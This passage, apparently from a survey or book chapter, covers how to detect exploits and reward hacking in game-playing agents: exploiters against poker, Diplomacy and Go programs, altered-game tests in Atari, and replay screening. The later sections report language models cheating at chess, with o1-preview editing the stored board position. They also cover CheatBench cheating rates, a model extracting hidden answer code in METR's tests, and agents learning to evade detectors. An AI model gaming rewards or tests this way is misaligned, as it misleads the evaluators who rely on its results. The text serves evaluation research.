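Timbers and colleagues measured the gap in games where the exact answer is known. In one of these, a two-player no-limit poker game with a reduced choice of bets, they ran their exploiter against three deliberately terrible players. They compared it with an older method, local best response. *OpenHoldem* (2020) says this method looks one action ahead and assumes that both players then check or call to the end of the hand. The figures are total winnings from both seats, in big blinds, a standard unit of betting.

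| Player | Exact | Trained exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Moves at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

A poker player that always calls is among the easiest to exploit, yet the trained exploiter missed almost a third of the available winnings against it. Local best response found nearly all of them because it assumes its opponent will call for the rest of the hand, which is true of this player. Local best response did badly against the random player, while the trained exploiter did well. Running both and keeping the higher figure would give a better lower bound on exploitability than either alone.

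A very strong opponent can fail to reveal how exploitable an agent is. In Leduc, a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard actor-critic method and matched it against a near-perfect equilibrium player. The equilibrium player won, but by only about 30% as much as a best response would have. An exact calculation showed that the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a player that moves at random.

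### When the exploiter finds nothing

An exploiter learns from its successes, and against a good agent it may not have any. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess agent by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and trained exploiters against saved versions of it. The exploiters learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved at 100,000 steps or later. The researchers think the exploiters never won a game against these later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The agent was still beatable, since it couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5, so the exploiters' failure is better evidence of their own limits than of the agent's strength.

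Researchers can give an exploiter a head start. The Pokémon and Diplomacy teams started theirs from a network that could already play, and the Go researchers described below first trained theirs against weaker versions of the target. Even so, a failed search shows only that one method, with a given amount of computing, found no weakness.

In chess and Go, the size of the exploitability bound isn't very informative. Any imperfect player probably loses to some sequence of moves, and a strong player with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a player that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how much training the exploiter needs, which distinguishes these two players.

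### Exploiters and experts in Diplomacy and Pokémon

SearchBot is hard to test with an exploiter because an exploiter needs a vast number of games, and SearchBot takes at least a minute to choose its orders each turn. The Diplomacy team therefore trained a fast network to imitate SearchBot and set an exploiter against six copies of that network. The exploiter scored at least 42%, about three times an equal share. Another exploiter scored at least 54% against six copies of the blueprint.

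To test SearchBot, the team brought in Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. In each game, one of them played against six copies of the same agent, and they played 35 games against each of three agents.

| Opponents | Trained exploiter | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Six copies of DipNet, an earlier agent | – | 39.1% |
| Six blueprints | at least 54% | 22.5% |
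| Six imitations of SearchBot | at least 42% | – |
| Six SearchBots | – | 5.7% |

The experts scored much less than an equal share against SearchBot, and the paper's abstract calls it unexploitable by expert humans, which is fair for these 35 games. But the same experts scored only 22.5% against the blueprint, while a trained exploiter scored more than twice that. The experts clearly missed many ways to exploit the blueprint, and may have missed some in SearchBot too. The researchers expect SearchBot to be much less exploitable than its imitation because the imitation is the weaker player. That is likely, but the imitation may also lack some of SearchBot's faults, and an exploiter trained against the imitation would never learn to use them.

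In Pokémon, Angliss and colleagues could train exploiters directly against the agents. They took the highest-rated agent from each of four groups, trained with 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams respectively. Each exploiter started as a network that imitates human players, which had won 4 of 100 games against the one-team agent. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of their games against all four agents. These win rates are lower bounds on how often the best possible opponent would win, and they must be close to the true values because no win rate can exceed 100%.

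The one-team agent is also the only one of the four that the researchers tested against people. It won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against a player who had qualified for the World Championships. So it played well even though it was completely exploitable. The human testers had begun to notice this, reporting that it played noticeably worse in certain situations and that a strong player could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

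### KataGo

The most thorough test of this kind used KataGo, the strongest Go program anyone could download at the time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained exploiters, which they call adversaries, by having them play against KataGo instead of copies of themselves. An adversary could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to its weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

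The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo was using, a few hopeless enemy stones inside an area could stop that area from counting. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

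The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a quite different attack. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. KataGo can search ahead before it moves, and the number of visits measures how much it searches.

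| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the rule against early passing in the first two rows but not in the last two. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 visits, it already plays much better than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware. More search helps KataGo, but not enough to make it safe.

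Win rates this high could mean that the adversary is simply a better Go player. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle. The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human professionals, but human amateurs beat the adversary, so it can't be winning through general strength. A rating can hide a cycle like this, but here it is the best evidence that an agent is exploiting its opponent. The cycle was also unexpected, because some theorists had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the matching "spinning top" pattern in chess, with cycles becoming rarer among stronger players. But such surveys cover players who are trying to play well, whereas the adversary was trained only to beat KataGo and ended up playing in a way that ordinary players never do.

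An adversary can win few games against a new opponent even when that opponent has the weakness it exploits. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned its strategy by studying its games and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero. On a public Go server, he won over 90% of his games against a top KataGo player. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a game hopeless for the other player. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo in the same way. The programs shared the weakness, but the adversary's particular way of exploiting it didn't carry over well.

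### Repairs that did not hold

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on games that started with the ring trap already under way, which made up 0.08% of its training games. This worked against the existing adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network searching only 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks. It began winning again, taking 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same trap. The earlier score of 0 out of 50 had shown that KataGo could handle one fixed opponent, but it was little evidence that the weakness was gone. Testing any repair of this kind requires a newly trained exploiter. The retraining took more computing for each win than before, so the researchers think that giving KataGo much more defensive training might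 eventually make exploiting it require too much computing to be practical.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had at least twice as much of the special training. New adversaries beat both. One won 91% of its games against the December network at 512 visits. It repeatedly got KataGo to give away two stones and never used the ring trap. This exploit works less well than the ring trap when KataGo searches a lot. A human expert was again able to reproduce the attacks.

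An exploiter's win rate doesn't identify the weakness it exploits. The first two adversaries won 99.9% and 100% of their games against KataGo without search, but the repair for the first did nothing to stop the second. The researchers had to look at the games to find out which repair was needed.

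## Changing the game or measuring a second result

Testing against a new opponent usually can't expose an agent that exploits the scoring rule or a bug in the game program, and many games have no opponent to replace. In these cases, the tester can still check for exploitation from results alone, either by recording a second result that training didn't reward or by running the trained agent in a slightly different version of the game.

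In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo starts on the bottom floor and tries to reach the top, where monkeys are holding her joey. She earns points for punching monkeys and collecting fruit as well as for reaching the joey. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys because this earns more points in total than climbing. Their agents got relatively high scores without completing the level. An evaluator can detect this by counting completed levels as well as points.

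A second result is useful if the intended skill would raise it and the exploit would not. Recording whether the boat finished the race would have exposed the CoastRunners agent. In Kangaroo, survival time would be a poor choice because an agent that punches every monkey may survive for a long time. The tester has to know the game's intended goal, which Delfosse and colleagues took from its documentation.

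They then repaired the agents by adding a reward based on the distance to the joey, and the new agents completed the level every time. If punching monkeys really earns the most points, then by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, a bonus made only of differences in potential would have left punching the best policy. So the added reward either changed the task or steered the agents away from punching before they had learned how many points it earned. In both cases, level completion is no longer an independent test of these agents, because rewarding them for approaching the joey is close to rewarding them for completing the level.

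### When more capable agents do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used a second result to study exploits systematically. They trained agents on a proxy reward, then measured the true reward, which played no part in training. In their four simulated environments, the agent drives some of the cars on a highway, sets social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gives insulin to a diabetic patient, or flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

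For each of nine proxies, they trained neural networks that varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

| Environment | How the proxy differed from the true reward | True reward fell | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
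| Traffic | Used average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measured speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalised health costs too little | No | No |
| COVID | Left out political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gave too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalised shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Used health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

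The clearest sudden drop came when cars had to merge onto a highway and the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed traffic a little, while larger networks stopped theirs on the ramp and never merged them.

An invented example shows how leaving a car on the ramp can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 1,500 metres to go. If the last car merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive in 60 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. The average speed, counting the stopped car as 0, rises from 25 to 28.6. But if the stopped car takes ten minutes to arrive, the average commute rises from 60 seconds to 76.

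A tester who had checked commute times only for the smaller networks would have had little warning of this. Testers therefore need to measure the second result again for every new agent, even if earlier agents did well.

A second result is worth measuring even when it correlates strongly with the first. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and the true reward usually correlated positively, even in fully trained agents whose true reward had fallen. The same caution applied to scores against Axelrod's eight representatives once evolution had selected players for those scores.

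The overall trend can also hide individual exploits. One proxy reward in Riverraid favored surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks generally did better on both, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints, which earn points. But some agents earned a high proxy reward by using a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. A motionless plane passes no checkpoints, so these agents' individual game scores should have revealed the exploit.

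The count of five failures depends on how the researchers varied the agents and defined the true reward. When they trained agents for longer instead of enlarging their networks, the true reward also fell for a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The glucose failure is debatable because patients might disagree about which treatment is better. Agents with larger networks lowered the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a loss because they took the view of a poorer patient who wants the cheapest treatment, not one who prefers the safer treatment.

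For cases where nobody can measure the true reward often enough to use it, the researchers inspected behaviour by comparing each agent's choices during a run with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. The results were uneven. One detector ranked a problematic agent above an acceptable one 89% of the time in one traffic task but 45% of the time in the COVID task, where guessing would give 50%.

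### Why training on the second result spoils it

If developers add a useful second result to the training reward, they may repair a known exploit, but they can no longer use that result as a test. Level completion was informative in Kangaroo because training didn't favour tricks that raised it without the intended skill. If training rewards level completion, it will favour any such trick that the agent finds.

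*Goodhart's law* is the usual name for this problem, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how it tends to develop. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes along with real quality, but later the agent reaches unusual behaviour that scores mostly on superficial features. Pan and colleagues expect the same problem with their detectors, because an agent that trains against a detector may learn to evade it.

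In the invented boat race, the boat trained on the bigger prize still circled the lagoon before finishing, so a tester who counted only finishes would have missed the problem. Adding the second result to the old score creates a new proxy, and almost any proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. Developers who reward one second result therefore need to measure another that they keep out of training.

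Choosing among finished agents produces a milder form of the same effect. Suppose a team has 20 agents that each complete half their levels in the long run. If it tests each agent on ten levels and keeps the best, there is a 68% chance that the best agent completed at least eight. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, warn that reporting the best score from a training run introduces this bias, and advise testing the chosen agent again.

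### How an altered-game test works

An altered-game test asks whether the agent's score depends on a particular feature of the game. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy so that the agent can't learn the new version during the test.
2. Change one feature of the game and leave everything else alone.
3. Have the agent play enough games in both versions to measure the difference.
4. Compare the difference with a baseline, such as the scores of people or of a player that moves at random.

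To test for an exploit of the scoring rule, the tester has to change whatever produces the points, for example by removing the monkeys from Kangaroo. A frozen policy no longer learns from its reward, so changing only the number of points won't affect its moves unless it can read the score on the screen.

The baseline matters because a change can make points easier or harder to get for everyone. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore subtract the random player's score. If $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the random player's, the performance change is

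$$\frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

In one altered version of the game Asterix, the random player's score rose from 219 to 2,063. An agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, fell from 8,588 to 5,594. That looks like a drop of 35%, but the formula gives

$$\frac{(5{,}594 - 2{,}063) - (8{,}588 - 219)}{8{,}588 - 219} \approx -0.58,$$

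a drop of 58%. The agent lost more than half of its advantage over random play.

### Sticky actions and memorised games

The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so in the usual research version of its games the same moves always led to the same result. An agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. To show this, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, an algorithm that replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries random moves to find a better one. The Brute outscored DQN, the first algorithm to reach human-level play in a large share of Atari games, in two of five games.

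Their remedy is called sticky actions. At each step, the game ignores the agent's new choice $a$ with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the last action instead:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1 - \varsigma, \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25, which makes the average delay only a third of a step. An agent that watches the screen can usually correct for this delay, but a memorised sequence can't. If the sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%.

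| Game | Brute, fixed game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, fixed game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's largest loss was 11%. In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute had wrongly ranked above DQN in the fixed game.

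Unlike in an altered-game test, the algorithms in this experiment trained with sticky actions as well as being scored with them. The results therefore show that the Brute's way of learning needs a repeatable game, but not whether a particular finished player has memorised its moves. Machado and colleagues also reproduce an experiment by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone that is closer to an altered-game test, using evolved players on 61 games. Players that had memorised the fixed game did significantly worse when it became slightly random. Players that had evolved with some randomness scored lower in the fixed game but were less affected by randomness.

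Other kinds of randomness are less suitable. A random start leaves the rest of the game predictable, so methods like the Brute still do well. Machado and colleagues note that an agent can also still use a perfectly timed sequence of moves to trigger a bug in Q\*bert. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones could send a careful Q\*bert player off the edge, while sticky actions usually leave the player time to cancel a dangerous move.

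Sticky actions do little against exploits that don't need exact timing. An agent can keep punching monkeys even if some punches come slightly late.

### HackAtari

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so Blüml and colleagues altered the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 200 altered versions. Most are simplifications, meant to be no harder than the original for a player who understands the game.

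The experiments tested six deep reinforcement learning algorithms: PPO, IMPALA, DQN and three extensions of DQN. The main comparison covered 17 games and 32 altered versions, though one algorithm was available for only 12 of the games. The agents had already trained with sticky actions on 200 million frames of the original games, about 38 days of continuous play.

For comparison, 128 people each played one of 15 games. They practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. The table gives average scores before and after the change, excluding unusually high and low results.

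| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts disabled | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: enemies disabled | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
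| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |

The changes affected IMPALA least of the six algorithms, but its performance still fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games. People improved on 13 games and did worse on the other two, Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist, where the changes are hard to call simplifications. The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man isn't obviously easier than the old one, and the police cars in Bank Heist chase the player constantly.

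The paper's full results are more mixed than its abstract's claim that agents "systematically exhibit huge performance drops". In the game Star Gunner with motionless flyers, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106. In another version of Freeway with stopped cars, PPO improved from 31 to 39 while one extension of DQN fell from 33 to 0. An agent's response evidently depends on both the algorithm and the change to the game.

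The human comparison has weaknesses too. Only eight or nine people played each game on average, and in Boxing they scored below random play in both versions. Everyone played the altered version last, so some of the improvement could come from practice, although any tiredness would have lowered their scores. Beginners also have more room to improve than agents with weeks of training. But practice is unlikely to explain the gains in Kangaroo and Seaquest, where the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions don't overlap.

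### Does a drop show an exploit?

An agent's score may drop in a modified game simply because the input is unfamiliar. A network that has always seen monkeys in Kangaroo may respond almost arbitrarily when they are gone, so even an agent that knew how to climb might score 0. Counting completed levels avoids this problem because the agent plays the original game. In Kangaroo the two tests support each other, and the level count is the stronger evidence.

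Simplifying the game answers part of the objection, because even a skilled player might do worse if the altered game were harder. Human scores help to check that the altered game is easier and that someone who has learned the original can adapt without further training. An agent that fails at a simplified game where beginners improve probably hasn't learned the original the way people do.

An agent that does badly when the game is changed need not have been exploiting anything. In Boxing, colouring the agent's boxer red reduced the scores of all six algorithms from at least 77 points to below zero. Recognising your own boxer by its colour is sensible, and the agents had no reason to learn another way, whereas people have years of practice at recognising things in new colours.

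A second alteration can help separate these explanations. In Riverraid, limiting when the plane could fire cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 933, but this is weak evidence that the agent depended on shooting. Changing only the game's colours cut the score to 368, well below the 1,476 that random play earned. Unfamiliar pictures are therefore enough to ruin this agent's play, and limiting its fire also creates unfamiliar pictures, because targets it would normally have shot remain on the river. In Freeway, making the cars black reduced PPO's score only from 31 to 25, while stopping them reduced it to 8. This agent seems to depend more on how the cars move than on how they look.

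Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that work from the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance, and in Kangaroo without dangers they also scored 0. New colours can't explain those failures, but the absence of monkeys was still new to these agents, so this control doesn't fully answer the objection either.

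### Guessing what to change

The main limit of the altered-game test is that the tester has to guess which feature to change. A tester who suspects that an agent gets its points from the monkeys in Kangaroo can remove them, but no one would have thought to remove the blinking platforms from Q\*bert until an agent had found them. A good result in an altered game shows only that the agent doesn't need the feature that the tester changed.

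Changing one feature at a time can also miss an exploit when the agent can rely on either of two cues, because removing one will leave its score intact. A game with 20 features that can be switched on or off has 20 single changes and 190 pairs to test, but over a million possible combinations.

A published set of changes may also lose its value as developers start to train for it. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge this risk for HackAtari. They argue that an agent that trained only on the original game and still handles enough variations has probably learned the intended task. That is reasonable, but it depends on whether the variations include one that would expose any shortcut the agent had learned.

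Knowing something about how the agent makes its decisions can improve the guess. When one Pong agent's decision rules suggested that it was following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, Delfosse and colleagues tested their agents with the opponent hidden.

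## Watching how the agent plays

Peter Krcah's jumping creatures exploited two successive scoring rules. The first rewarded the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Lehman and colleagues report that this produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally also a tall tower that scored well by standing still. The second rule rewarded how high the block that started lowest rose. A motionless tower earned nothing under this rule, but tall poles scored well by toppling into a somersault. Judging by the scores alone, these extremely tall creatures jumped nearly ten times better, and Krcah discovered the somersaults only by watching them.

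The figures gave Krcah a reason to look, but a powerful jumper with long legs could have produced them too. Watching the creatures ruled that out almost at once. It also suggests dividing the height of each jump by the creature's height, which might have caught the exploit. A pole that turns upside down lifts its foot by roughly its own length, while the early jumpers rose by about half their height, so the poles would have stood out. But there was little reason to calculate this before seeing a pole fall over.

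A replay shows what an agent does, but not always why it works. In another experiment from the collection, simulated soft robots evolved to have only a few cells, and drifted quickly across the ground while vibrating. Anyone watching could tell that this was odd, but could not have found the cause from the video alone. The simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, so a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out with enough force to move the robot along. Nick Cheney and his colleagues fixed this by changing the time steps, the minimum body size and the damping on contact with the ground.

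### What manual review costs

Game developers have also described noticing a suspicious number and then watching the agent play. Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020), in *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, interviewed 17 people who make agents for commercial games. Seven worked at large studios, four at independent studios and six in industrial research labs. The studio developers mostly wrote their agents' behaviour by hand, so the accounts of exploits in trained agents come from the labs, whose agents were demonstrations rather than finished products.

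Three of the people who trained agents said it was hard to predict an agent's behaviour from graphs of its training. A designer explained that the graphs were useful when the reward exactly matched the desired outcome. Otherwise, suspiciously high returns could mean the agent had found a way to earn rewards without completing the task. One engineer regularly recorded agents' attempts and asked whether the agents were fun to play against or seemed to be doing the right thing. But someone still had to judge the recordings by hand, and another engineer called evaluating each new version tedious.

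Nobody watches every game because it would take too long. If each game lasted five minutes, one person would need about 66 hours to watch the 798 games in a single training round of the evolution strategy that found the Q\*bert exploits. This is a rough estimate, and Jacob and colleagues don't give one of their own.

Having professional testers watch the agent helps only if they know what the designers want. A designer at a large studio warned that testers might mistake unusual but desirable behaviour for a bug. Smaller teams often had no testers. Some developers had automated a few simple checks, such as whether a character could find its way around. One had previously tested whether an agent had jumped at all since the game began, but found such tests impractical for a more open-ended game, where it was harder to specify in advance what an agent should do.

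### Screening replays automatically

A check for jumping is a simple move statistic, a figure computed from the trajectory instead of the result. For several exploits described earlier, it is easy to think of a suitable statistic in hindsight:

| Exploit | Statistic that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| The CoastRunners boat circles a lagoon | How often the boat returns to the same place |
| The Riverraid plane stays still at the start | The share of time that the plane moves forward |
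| The Melee agent lures its opponent over the edge | The share of knockouts that don't follow a hit by the agent |
| The rock-paper-scissors player always throws paper | The share of each throw |

A program can look for exploits that nobody has thought of by computing many such statistics and flagging games in which any of them is far from its usual value. If an agent uses an exploit in every game, comparing its games with one another won't reveal it, but comparing them with games by people or by a trusted agent might. Pan and colleagues' detectors used a trusted agent in this way, with results that ranged from good to no better than guessing.

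A screening program also raises false alarms. Suppose that an exploit occurs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of games, and that the program flags a fraction $d$ of those games and a fraction $f$ of the others. The share of flagged games that really contain the exploit is

$$\frac{\varepsilon d}{\varepsilon d + (1-\varepsilon) f}.$$

With invented but fairly generous values of $d = 0.95$ and $f = 0.02$, an exploit that occurs in half of all games accounts for 98% of the flags, while one that occurs in 1 game in 1,000 accounts for only 4.5%. In the second case, the program would flag about 2,100 of 100,000 games, and 95 of those would contain the exploit. A flag alone therefore doesn't establish that a game contains the exploit, but a person who watched the flagged games in random order would expect to see it after about 22 games, compared with 1,000 without the program.

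Language models can now review some of the transcripts. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents cheat at games and other tasks in *CheatBench*. For some tasks, a simple classifier checked the recorded events for cheating, and for others a language model read the whole transcript. Checking events can be very reliable if the tester already knows which event to look for, such as a request to a forbidden chess engine. A language model can also judge acts that nobody listed in advance, but it makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest games and misses 10% of dishonest ones, an agent that never cheats will appear to cheat in 5% of games, and one that always cheats will appear to cheat in 90%. Phan and colleagues also note that a language-model judge needs to resist prompt injection, which is text that acts as an instruction to the model reading it.

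### Language models at chess

Language models often write out their reasoning before they move, so reviewers can read that reasoning as well as the moves. In January and February 2025, Palisade Research had seven language models play chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. According to TIME, the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model and gave it a "scratchpad" where it could reason before its next move.

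OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. Only these two models tried without hints from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed prompting, and o1 and o3-mini, both newer than o1-preview, did not try at all. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". It then edited the stored position to give itself a dominant one, which made its opponent, Stockfish, resign. Morris (2025) writes in *Sore loser* that some models also got help from Stockfish itself.

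A win over Stockfish would have been suspicious even without the transcripts. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a comparison of more than 50 language models, OpenAI's o3 reached an Elo rating of 758 on its low reasoning setting. By the Elo formula, a player with that rating would beat one rated 3,000 about once in 400,000 games.

However, about five in six of o1-preview's attempts failed, and all of R1's did. A tester who saw only wins and losses would have had no evidence against R1 and would have greatly underestimated how often o1-preview tried. Transcripts are useful because they record failed attempts, which might succeed in another game or after a little more training.

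Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that the percentages are approximate because companies change their models without telling users. O1-preview had interfered more often in preliminary tests, which the researchers left out of the final study because the rate later dropped. Heavy demand also made R1's service unstable and gave the model less time to think, so the study probably underestimates how often R1 could have succeeded.

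The researchers concluded that models can recognise rules and deliberately choose to bypass them. Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that this conclusion drew objections almost immediately. One difficulty is that the models had no realistic chance of winning honestly, so a model told to beat Stockfish might treat the task as a test of whether it can find another way.

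### Newer models and the wording of the task

Phan and colleagues tested how much cheating depends on what the model is asked to do. They repeated a chess test by Goodhart Labs in which a model plays against Stockfish, without being told that Stockfish is its opponent, and can reach a chess engine from its own computer. The test counts any request to that engine during the game as cheating. The original instructions said that the test would measure the model's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues changed only this sentence, to ask about the model's chess ability with other players, and ran 20 games for each model with each wording.

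| Model | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30% | 0% |

They argue that the original sentence set an obviously impossible task and left the models unsure what was expected of them, which would make some of the requests to the engine a reasonable answer to a strange question. Alternatively, the models may have known that using the engine was wrong and been more willing to do it when they couldn't win otherwise. The record of engine requests looks the same in both cases. But GPT-6 Astra still used the engine in 3 of its 20 games with the new wording, and those are harder to excuse.

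CheatBench has its own chess and Go games, which start from a position that favours the tested model, so an honest win is possible. The opponent's files contain a clue that leads to an engine, and using the engine counts as cheating. The last column is the average over all ten of the benchmark's categories, most of which don't involve games.

| Model | Cheating in chess and Go | Average over all categories |
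|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with Palisade's because the opponents, instructions and opportunities differ. But they show that the problem did not end with o1-preview, and that a model's clean record in board games is weak evidence that it won't cheat at other tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, never cheated at chess or Go but cheated in every creative-writing episode.

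A rate of zero is also ambiguous, since a model may have found the engine and left it alone, or may never have found it. Transcripts can show which happened. Phan and colleagues found that on four of the benchmark's other tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and acted on fewer of those they found.

How often a model cheats also depends on the software that connects it to its tools. Claude Opus 5 never cheated in the board games when it ran in its developer's own software, but it cheated in 26% of games in a general-purpose alternative. Kimi K3 cheated in 31% of games in its developer's software and 14% in the alternative. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions reduced cheating at chess to 0% of games for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87%.

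### Scoring a run that contains cheating

Once reviewers have found cheating, they have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It passes honestly three times, fails honestly three times and passes by cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four cheating runs are excluded.

This choice had a large effect outside games when METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test or used disallowed methods. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

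| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

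The headline figure therefore depended on METR's inspection as well as on the model's performance, because any cheating METR missed would have counted as success, even under the strictest of the three treatments.

### What reviewers miss

A reviewer who watches 20 randomly chosen games has only an 18% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 1 game in 100. Watching the highest-scoring games first helps if the exploit adds many points, as the blinking platforms in Q\*bert did, but doesn't help much if it adds only a few.

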